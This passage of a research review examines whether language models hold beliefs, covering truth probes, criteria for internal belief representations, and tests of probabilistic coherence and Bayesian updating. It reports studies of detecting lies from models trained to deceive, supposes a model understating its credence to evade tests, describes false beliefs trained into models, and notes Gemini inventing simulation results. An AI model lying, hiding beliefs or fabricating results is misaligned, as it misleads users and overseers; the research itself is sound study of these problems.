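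Among ordinary models that were only prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and the token-probability classifier did much worse. Only the detector that read the models' reasoning still worked well, with an average accuracy of 82 percent across lies and honest answers. But Cooney had selected these models partly because their hidden beliefs showed in their reasoning, which gave that detector an advantage.

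## Four criteria for a belief inside the network

The early truth probes failed partly because their designers had no agreed account of what they were looking for. Herrmann and Levinstein tried to supply one by proposing that something inside a model should count as a belief only to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

### Why look inside

Ramsey and Savage inferred beliefs from choices because they could observe what people did but not what went on in their heads. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that a language model's behavior offered little evidence about belief, because models had no bodies, made no long-term plans and perhaps had no preferences. But anyone with a model's parameters could read and change every activation.

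They therefore suggested looking for an internal representation of truth. By this they mean a mechanism with which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and then combines that mark with other information to work out what to write. Finding one would help check a model's explanations. For example, a model that interviews job applicants might choose partly by race or gender and then justify its choices by the applicants' experience.

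Their view of behavior is now out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a large task into steps, write code in several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. If an agent sees a test fail, rewrites one function and runs the test again, the obvious explanation is that it believed the function was at fault and wanted the test to pass. A long programming session contains many such episodes.

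Goldstein and Levinstein add that training may produce only shallow tendencies that shift with the prompt, and that new sessions start without memory of earlier ones. An agent can still have a view about the code during one session, even if it remembers nothing in the next.

Internal access is also less complete than the 2024 argument assumed. Outsiders can't read the activations of many commercial models, so behavior now gives them more evidence about those models. A better reason to look inside today is that some beliefs may not show in behavior. A model that always stated half its real credence could pass the tests of Yamin and colleagues, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the understatement.

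### What a text predictor can represent

The search would be pointless if a text predictor couldn't represent truth at all. Emily Bender and her co-authors made an objection like Shanahan's in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that reproduce patterns from their training text without understanding them.

Levinstein and Herrmann give the same answer to this as they gave to Shanahan, that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, where a system with some grasp of physics can predict the next word more easily. They add that the skeptical argument would also apply to people, whose minds do a great deal of statistical learning, and that models have acquired abilities nobody trained them for directly, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

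So a text predictor could represent the world, and some of the best evidence that one did comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the transformer's activations. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

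A probe could have worked out the position from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. The researchers therefore changed the activations to match a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model was using what the probes had found. Later work suggests that it also relied on many separate, narrow rules.

Ordinary language models can also track something hidden. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave such models long sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. Linear probes could recover these probabilities from the models' activations.

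The probes might have detected only the model's forecast of the next symbol, rather than a belief about the hidden state. Suppose a process has two hidden states. In both, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is always 0 in one state and always 1 in the other. The next-symbol forecast is the same in both states, so a probe that distinguishes them must be detecting something else. The researchers therefore used next-symbol forecasts as a comparison. In one process, these forecasts already contained all the information about the hidden states, and the activations showed nothing extra, as expected.

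Representing a board or a hidden process is not the same as marking sentences as true. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

### Accuracy and charity

To meet the accuracy condition, a representation must be mostly right about questions whose answers the model should know. If it marks sentences as true or false, most of the marks should be correct. If it comes in degrees, it should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also testing it on claims that no one could reasonably be sure of, such as "The Milky Way contains an even number of stars."

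Their reason is that beliefs should help explain a model's success. If a supposed belief is often wrong but the mistakes don't affect the model's performance, something else must explain that performance.

The accuracy condition is close to Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein note that someone interpreting an unknown language would start with statements about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and leave monetary policy for later. Similarly, they require accuracy only on settled questions that the model's training should have covered.

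Lewis's version of charity would suggest a different condition, that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. A researcher who controls a model's training data can fill it with falsehoods, and the model might then be reasonable to believe them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a similar case in 2025. Its researchers trained false claims into models, which mostly stuck to them when asked to criticize a text containing them or when another model argued against them. Models that had only read the false claims in a prompt gave them up much more readily.

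A probe that correctly detected such an implanted belief would score lower on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness is the more attractive condition in philosophy, and that it may suit models trained on specially prepared data. They choose accuracy because it is much easier to check, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also think a model succeeds because its beliefs are true, and that reasonable beliefs alone wouldn't explain its success.

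Accuracy alone can't identify beliefs, as the early probes showed, and the most accurate probe may not be the one that best measures a model's beliefs. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 10 of 100 test sentences. A perfect probe for its beliefs would score 90 percent, while a probe that worked out the right answers from information the model ignores might score 100. It therefore makes more sense to require a good score than to look for the best one. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to take a method that works for true beliefs and later extend it to systematic mistakes.

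### Coherence

A representation meets the coherence condition if the sentences it marks as true are consistent, or if its degrees of confidence roughly obey the probability axioms. It must also cover combinations of sentences. If a method can show whether a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was a French author, it should also work on a sentence that joins the two claims with "and", in either order. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same result.

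The coherence condition comes most directly from decision theory. Savage and Jeffrey assigned credences to propositions and their logical combinations, and Davidson thought attitudes that didn't fit together wouldn't be beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein also give a practical reason for the condition. If a probe indicates that a model is sure that seven is larger than two but doubts that two is smaller than or equal to seven, a researcher can't say what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

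A test of coherence, unlike a test of accuracy, can include questions whose answers are disputed or unknown. A researcher doesn't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

A researcher can also check how a probe responds to context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested probes on claims that followed supporting, contradicting or irrelevant sentences. Only the supporting and contradicting sentences should affect whether a probe classifies the claim as true, but irrelevant ones often changed the result too.

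Even perfect coherence wouldn't be enough to show that a probe measures belief. If an author described a fictional world completely and without contradictions, a probe that detected what was true in that world would satisfy all the laws of logic and probability, but it wouldn't measure what the model believes about the real world.

### Uniformity

The uniformity condition requires that the same representation work across different subjects, and that researchers can decode it the same way each time. Suppose a direction in a model's activations means "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers. A researcher would have to know a sentence's subject matter before she could interpret the result. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two ways of decoding, even though both use the same line in activation space.

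Savage's theory has no such condition, because it doesn't depend on how a person stores her credences. But interpreters do rely on something similar. They would struggle to understand a stranger who nodded to mean "yes" when the subject was food and "no" when it was the weather.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic condition. A model might track truth differently for every subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs. But researchers couldn't read its beliefs about a new subject without first collecting labelled sentences about that subject.

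What counts as uniform can therefore change with the available methods. For instance, a model may evaluate "A and B" by evaluating A and B first and combining the results in a later layer. If researchers had a general rule for which layer to read, they could apply it to every sentence, even though the results were in different layers. They would have to fix the rule before testing it on new sentences, because otherwise they could keep adding exceptions until it fitted any data.

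The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), some models had no consistent truth direction, though more capable models did better. High uniformity wouldn't prove much by itself, because a probe that detects the word "not" works equally well for statements about cities, numbers and animals.

### Use and the umbrella

The use condition requires the model to use the representation to produce its output, in the way that one uses a belief. This reflects the role of credences in decision theory. A probe alone can't establish use, because activations may contain information that later layers ignore. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the idea that models represent features as directions, distinguishes between forming a representation and using it.

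Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the test with the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry". Suppose a researcher has found a truth direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and $h$ is the model's vector for this sentence. The sentence's position along the truth direction is $v\cdot h$, which is high because the model gets this fact right. She then replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h-c\,v.$$

This lowers the position by $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. If $v$ is $(1,0)$, $h$ is $(3,2)$ and $c$ is 6, the new vector is $(-3,2)$, which is on the false side.

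If the model advises someone to take an umbrella on a rainy walk before the change, but afterwards advises leaving it at home because it won't help, this is evidence that the model was using the representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's other example, "75 is bigger than 50", the same change should make the model worse at a task that depends on comparing the numbers.

A large enough change in any direction may spoil a model's answers, so the researcher should also try an equally large change in a random direction. She should check, too, that the model can still answer questions unrelated to umbrellas.

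The test is simpler for grammar. After "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and changing its representation from plural to singular should reverse this. The effects of a belief are harder to predict because they depend on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform people or to deceive them, but it would write very different things in each case. Use is also not enough to identify a belief, since a representation of a goal or of the plural also affects what a model writes.

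The best direction for reading truth may not be the best one for changing a model's answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a series of directions in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. The last direction in the series was the difference between the average vectors of two groups, such as true and false sentences. The directions that worked best for steering were usually closer to that end of the series than the ones that worked best for reading.

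The best direction for reading truth can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose the first number in a vector is truth plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first, which is the direction $(1,-1)$, reads truth best because it cancels the noise. But true and false sentences differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their averages points along $(1,0)$. Steering along $(1,-1)$ would also change the second number, and could create combinations that ordinary sentences rarely produce.

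So a researcher who shows accuracy with one direction and use with another hasn't shown that a single representation has both properties.

### Harding's criteria

The four conditions resemble those the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed earlier, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, for when a model represents a linguistic property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural. On her account, a pattern of activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property, for instance by marking a plural noun as singular.

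Herrmann and Levinstein match her information criterion with accuracy and her use criterion with their own. They don't need a separate criterion for misrepresentation, because a model that can mark sentences as true or false can also mark them wrongly. Coherence and uniformity generally have no counterpart in her account, since whether a noun is plural, for example, doesn't have to fit with a whole system of other claims.

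*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. On that view, the same activations might count as a representation when the model translates a sentence but not when it summarizes one, which makes it harder to explain what the model does in general. A truth direction would have the same problem if researchers tested it only by asking the model "true or false?". A belief about umbrellas, for example, should also affect the packing lists and stories about rain that the model writes.

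The conditions also don't transfer easily to other states of mind. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applied them to claims that language models have emotions. It found the strongest evidence for the use condition, because changing the supposed emotion changed the model's behavior, and partial support for coherence. But accuracy had no direct equivalent, since it is much less obvious what would make a state of calm inaccurate than what would make a belief about the weather false.

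### Testing all four

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on activations from the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds its results to. They also trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer's attention step.

In large models, the probes were good at distinguishing true from false sentences. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, so the probes did well on both accuracy and use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

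Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play certain basic roles. Their conclusion is the most direct support so far for the idea that one representation can meet all four criteria to some degree.

The finding about uniformity is harder to interpret, because training a probe on varied data can make separate representations look like one. Suppose a model's vectors contain three numbers. The first is 1 for true sentences about cities and −1 for false ones, the second does the same for arithmetic, and the third for animals. For any sentence, the numbers for the other two subjects are zero. A probe trained on cities and arithmetic together would learn the direction $(1,1,0)$ and classify both subjects perfectly, although the model has no single representation of truth. For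 sentences about animals, the probe would always output zero.

A test on a subject missing from the training data would show this. Mendozza and Søgaard tested probes across datasets, but as part of their measure of coherence, on which the results were moderate.

### Belief without an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief, including Savage's and Davidson's, don't require an internal representation, and that people explained each other's actions by beliefs and desires long before anyone could scan a brain. They reply that their conditions are for cases where researchers can look inside a system and want to know whether it is honest.

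A model could therefore fail Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still have beliefs on another theory. For example, a model's stated probabilities might predict its bets and diagnoses even though it represents truth differently for every subject. It would do well by Smolin and Wilder's standard, but Herrmann and Levinstein would say that attributing beliefs to it isn't very helpful. That seems too strict if we only want to predict the model's decisions, but the lack of a common representation of truth is a serious problem when checking whether it is lying about an unfamiliar subject.

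### Starting from behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start by studying what models do in many different situations. They doubt that probes can distinguish beliefs from similar states, such as acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman described acceptance as treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defense lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks.

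Acceptances guide actions, can concern any subject and have to be fairly consistent, so a representation of what a model accepts might meet many of the conditions for belief. Philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, from acceptances, which depend on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too crude to detect this difference. The probes would also have trouble with fragmented beliefs, where a person believes different things in different contexts. For example, someone may know when planning a trip that a station is closed, but still walk there out of habit.

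Researchers may also impose their own concepts on a model. Friedman and Duede note that Othello probes gave very different results when researchers described the game in terms of the two players' turns instead of black and white.

They draw a comparison with research on electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in the electric fields they produce. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a new filtering mechanism. Similarly, a probe tested only on isolated sentences might miss how a model handles truth when it is advising someone or writing code.

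Friedman and Duede propose varying a model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and observing how its behavior changes. For example, Duede and coauthors found that invented answers read more like stories than accurate ones do. Users could therefore check story-like answers more carefully, even if no one has found a truth direction. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the model is mistaken or lying, which is one of the main things researchers hope to learn from probes.

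Combining the two approaches may also make acceptance easier to detect. A researcher could use the prompt to raise the stakes of a mistake and see whether the probe's result changes, then restore the original stakes and add evidence about the claim. If the probe detects a belief, its result should change only with the evidence, so a result that changes with the stakes may mean the probe is detecting acceptance. Friedman and Duede warn that designing suitable data for such tests would be a research project in itself, but they don't reject internal methods altogether. In their example, scientists learned which signals to use by watching the fish hunt, but they still had to study how the fish processed those signals to find the filter.

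## Whether a model's probabilities obey the probability axioms

A test of coherence requires only several probabilities that the axioms connect, not the right answers or access to a model's activations. Yamin and colleagues checked diagnoses with the law of iterated expectation, which for probabilities amounts to the law of total probability.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 percent chance of having a certain illness. In other contexts, it gives a 30 percent chance of a fever, and a chance of the illness of 50 percent with a fever and 20 percent without one. These answers imply that the chance of the illness is

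$$0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.2=0.29.$$

The direct answer is 9 percentage points lower. At least one of the four numbers has to change, but the test doesn't show which. Raising the direct answer to 29 percent would remove the contradiction, and so would lowering the chance of illness without a fever to about 7 percent.

Simpler tests compare only two answers. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, "rain and wind" can't be more probable than "rain", and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in another conversation, an 88 percent chance that it would not.

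Such answers allow a Dutch book, and they are also less accurate than they could be. If we lower both numbers by 11.5 points, to 23.5 and 76.5 percent, they add up to 100 percent. Their squared errors then sum to 1.17 instead of 1.20 if the blockade happens, and 0.11 instead of 0.14 if it doesn't, so the corrected numbers are more accurate either way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set improves on it.

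### A human pattern in early models

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked for the probability of each event and of several combinations, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should always give zero. For example,

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

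The results were usually not zero, and the errors followed a pattern also seen in experiments on people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra plus sign, like this one, were too high, and those with two extra were off by about twice as much. The larger models made smaller errors. When the researchers repeated a question, answers near 0.5 also varied more than answers near 0 or 1, as people's do.

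To explain the pattern, Zhu and Griffiths borrowed a theory from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$ but can't read it off directly. She imagines or remembers $N$ cases, counts how many fit, and combines the count with a prior expectation centered on one half, whose strength is $\beta$. On average, she reports

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

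With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, she reports $0.8\theta+0.1$ for an event with underlying probability $\theta$. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.5 for rain or cold. She reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two reports minus the third should equal zero, but the result is 0.10 because each report includes the constant 0.1, and adding two of these constants and subtracting one leaves 0.1.

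If the theory is right, incoherent answers can come from coherent beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that it may apply to language models because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference. But their results fit equally well with the rival theory in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), that people's estimates differ from probability theory because of random noise in recalling cases. If a person misreads each remembered case with probability $d$, her average report is $(1-2d)\theta+d$. With $d=0.1$ this is again $0.8\theta+0.1$, so averages can't distinguish the two theories. A model could also produce the same pattern by avoiding extreme numbers or by answering 0.5 to everything, though the second would give larger errors.

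Both theories predict that people will pass the simplest test, which is whether their probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. Reports of 0.34 for rain and 0.66 for no rain pass, although both are too close to one half. For three equally likely and mutually exclusive events, the reports would be about 0.37 each and add up to about 1.10. A model that handles negation well may therefore still be incoherent. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with people on several such rules. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to almost exactly 1 in such a comparison.

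### Errors that come from the way of asking

Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. In many items, one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked Jev separately whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

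Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, while the sum of its probabilities for a label and that label's negation differed from 1 by only 0.064. Even the smaller error was about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce.

Exactly one of the three labels always applies, so coherent probabilities for single labels must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.38, so Li and colleagues could detect a bias without knowing any of the correct labels. The formula $(1-2d)\theta+d$ gives this average if $d$ is 0.14. With the same $d$, it predicts an average of 0.62 for questions about "either" of two labels, which matches what they found. It also predicts 0.62 for "not" questions, since ruling out one label is equivalent to saying that one of the other two applies, but the actual average was 0.67. Jev's answers therefore depend partly on the wording,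 which neither theory of human judgment explains.

For comparison, Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and measured its probabilities in two ways. They compared the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", and they asked the model to write down a probability. The probabilities of a label and its negation should sum to 1. On average, the token probabilities summed to 0.74 and the written ones to 1.05. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favored "no" for both the label and its negation.

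If both techniques accurately measured a single incoherent belief, they should have shown the same error. They didn't, so at least part of the incoherence must come from the techniques. Researchers who use only one of them can't tell how much.

### Total probability in seven frontier models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether newer models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer a hidden fact from evidence. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives the accuracy of both kinds and the sources' track records.

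One of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. Given the evidence, the right probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant then has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it isn't, so the overall chance is

$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a fresh context and compared a model's direct answer, $p$, with the total, $D$, that followed from its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds:

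$$r=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

In the patient example, where the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.29, the gap in log-odds is about −0.49. Near a probability of one half, a log-odds gap of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

The average absolute gap over 90 tests ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.12. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, the direct answer typically differed from the calculated one by less than two percentage points.

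All seven models were nearly perfect on the simpler items that stated every probability. They did worse when the prompt used words such as "usually", and worst when the claim also combined several smaller claims. On those items, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A gap can be random or persistent. If it is 0.5 in one wording, −0.4 in a second and −0.1 in a third, the model's answers are unstable but show no consistent bias. If it is about 0.3 in all three, asking again won't remove it. Potash therefore used three wordings for some items and averaged the gaps. Even for a coherent model with random gaps of about 0.5, an average of three would typically differ from zero by $0.5/\sqrt3$, or 0.29, so he subtracted this remaining noise from his estimates.

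Four models had persistent incoherence that chance was unlikely to explain. It was small for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.08, and between 0.27 and 0.35 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini and Haiku. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but its persistent part was estimated at 0.11, compared with 0.28 for Gemini. This suggests that averaging would help GLM more, although the margins of error overlap. The three wordings were also very similar (for example, "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that"), so larger changes in wording might remove some of the gaps that Potash counts as persistent.

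Most of the persistent incoherence was tied to particular items. A model's direct answer might be higher than its own calculation for one item and lower for another, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't help. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence, either across models or across different wordings of a question given to the same model.

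Within every model, direct answers also tended to be further from the truth where the gap was larger. Their average error was two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a user can calculate the gap without knowing the truth, so a large gap is a practical warning that the answer may be wrong.

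A gap between a model's direct answer and its calculated one doesn't show which to trust. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answers were usually worse than its calculated ones, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were usually better. Overall, the calculated answer was closer to the truth less than half the time for every model.

### One conversation or many

Potash's models could not see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single conversation in which earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. They used 30 sets of forecasting questions, ten for each of three tests. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate conversations.

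| Test | First claim | Second claim | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | Someone who is not a Democrat wins it | 50%, 55% |
| Order | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026 | Russia controls at least 75% | 60%, 80% |
| Rewording | A conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | The death toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% |

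In separate conversations, Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B failed more than half the sets in nearly every test. In a single conversation, all three did much better, with Gemini failing 10 percent of the sets and Gemma one of the 30.

The failure rates for separate conversations exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure, so answers of 35 and 66 percent for a claim and its negation count the same as 35 and 88 percent. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so even a model with a stable, coherent opinion would have failed some of the tests.

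They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists across conversations. But the good results within a conversation are weak evidence of belief, because a model that has already written 0.35 only has to subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the negation. Anna could do the same with a guess if she remembered it. A researcher could check for this by replacing the model's first answer with an invented 0.9. If the model then gave the negation 0.1, its coherence would come from the number in the context rather than from an opinion about the event.

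Asking each question in a fresh context is a fairer test of whether a model has a settled credence than asking them all in one conversation, provided that the researcher averages repeated answers and allows for noise. It is less fair as a comparison with people, who can remember their earlier answers and correct contradictions. For that comparison, either the model should have its earlier answers available or the people should answer related questions without seeing the connection. A single conversation is also the better test of whether a model will stay consistent during one task.

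Separate conversations may also produce different but equally coherent opinions. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as one coherent view. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.2 and its negation 0.8 in half of its contexts, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other half. A researcher who asks about the claim in the first kind of context and the negation in the second gets 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6 instead of 1, so the model looks incoherent. If she asks both questions many times across both kinds of context, the averages approach 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1.

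Averaging doesn't work as well for the law of total probability, because the law multiplies probabilities. Suppose a model has two equally common views of a patient:

| | Fever | Illness with fever | Illness without fever | Illness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| Second view | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 10% | 34% |

Each view is coherent, but the averages in the last row are not, since $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1$ is 0.40 rather than 0.34. Some of the persistent incoherence that Potash found could in principle come from such a mixture. To rule this out, he would have to check whether the answers are coherent within each line of reasoning, for instance by asking several copies of the model to continue from the same text.

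### Following Bayes' rule

Coherence also governs how probabilities should change when evidence arrives. If a hypothesis $h$ has the prior probability $P(h)$, Bayes' rule gives its probability after the evidence $e$ as

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_j P(e\mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}.$$

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models' probabilities obey the axioms, using invented proteins so that models couldn't rely on memory. In one example, a sample was equally likely to be any of four proteins, and the prompt described how a measurement varied for each. The observed value had a likelihood of about 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for another and almost zero for the remaining two. Bayes' rule therefore gives the first protein a probability of $0.354/(0.354+0.012)$, or about 0.97. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.64 when it had to answer immediately and 0.97 when it could reason first.

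A harder version required an integral with no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but had no way to run one, so it described one and made up the results. It assigned one protein a probability of 85 percent, when the correct value was 26 percent. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27 percent.

Since the prompts supplied all the necessary numbers, these results show that models can calculate, but not whether their own opinions are coherent. A version of the game Twenty Questions came closer to testing that. After each answer, a model judged how well different animals fitted all the answers so far. The researchers also asked it separately how likely each animal was to get a "yes" to each question, and combined these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the model's direct judgments soon diverged from the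 calculated ones. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also compared models' updated probabilities with those Bayes' rule would give. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact calculation did.

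Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.1, and a model estimates that a symptom is nine times as likely with the disease as without it. Bayes' rule then gives the disease a probability of 0.5. If the symptom is really only three times as likely, the correct answer is 0.25. A model that answers 0.3 is inconsistent with its own estimates, but it is closer to the correct answer than if it had followed Bayes' rule. It may have learned how much such symptoms usually matter without being able to state the likelihoods correctly.

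This could also explain why the calculated answers in Potash's test were often worse than the direct ones. Some coherent set of probabilities would always improve on an incoherent set, but keeping the model's probabilities for the parts and recalculating the whole from them won't necessarily produce that coherent set.

### What incoherence shows

Incoherent answers can mean that a model has no beliefs about a question, that its beliefs are incoherent, or that the measurement is poor. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation of the axioms shows only that the beliefs are incoherent, the technique misreports them, or both.

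Matta and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a technique gives the same result for paraphrases. If it does and the answers are still incoherent, the beliefs themselves are more likely to be incoherent. One of their own tests used pairs of questions such as where David Fincher was born and where the director of *Fight Club* was born. The model should have been at least as confident about the first, because the second also requires identifying the director. When they estimated confidence by repeated sampling, the model was more confident about the harder question 31 percent of the time. They attribute this to the model, but their sampling estimates also changed with paraphrases, so by their own standard the cause is uncertain. Some of the violations may also be chance, because they used only 16 samples per question.

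Stated and token probabilities passed this test more often, but mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1. They did much worse when Matta and colleagues compared a model's different answers to the same question. The stated probabilities of those answers should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average because the model was nearly certain of whichever answer it had just given. This makes it hard to interpret the stated probabilities as credences.

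People's probability judgments also violate the axioms. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants rated Linda, a fictional woman, as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Few would conclude that the participants had no beliefs about Linda, because their other answers and their actions make sense only if they have beliefs, and their mistakes follow patterns that psychologists can explain.

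A model, like a person, can reasonably be credited with beliefs that violate the probability axioms if its answers are stable enough to explain its other behavior. If its probability for a claim stays near 0.7 across fresh contexts, paraphrases and measurement techniques, and its bets follow that number, a probability of 0.4 for the negation suggests that the model has a belief but an incoherent one. If the number changes with every wording and predicts nothing else the model does, there is little reason to think the model has an opinion on the question, even if it can make its answers consistent when it sees them together.

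## How a model's beliefs change with evidence and with training

A language model's beliefs, if it has any, can change in two ways. Text in the context affects the model's answers only in that conversation, while training changes the parameters and so affects every later conversation. An experimenter can remove the effect of the text by starting a new conversation, but can't return a person to the state they were in before they heard a weather forecast. Formal epistemology's standard rule for learning from evidence fits changes within a context better than changes through training.

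### Conditionalization

The rule is conditionalization. When someone learns $e$ and nothing else, her new credence in a hypothesis $h$ should equal the credence in $h$ given $e$ that she had beforehand:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h)=P_{\text{old}}(h\mid e).$$

Bayes' rule relates only the credences a person has at one time. She could obey it in the morning and in the evening, yet change her mind in between for no reason. Conditionalization rules out changes made without a reason.

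The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its negation:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid\text{not }h)}.$$

Suppose Anna has a credence of 20 percent that a restaurant is closed, so her odds are 1 to 4. She then sees that its lights are off, which is four times as likely if it is closed as if it is open. Multiplying 1/4 by 4 gives even odds, or a credence of 50 percent.

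To test Anna on this, an experimenter would have to ask her what she would believe if the lights were off, and that question might influence her later answer. With a model, the experimenter can put each question to a separate copy.

### Comparing expected and observed updates

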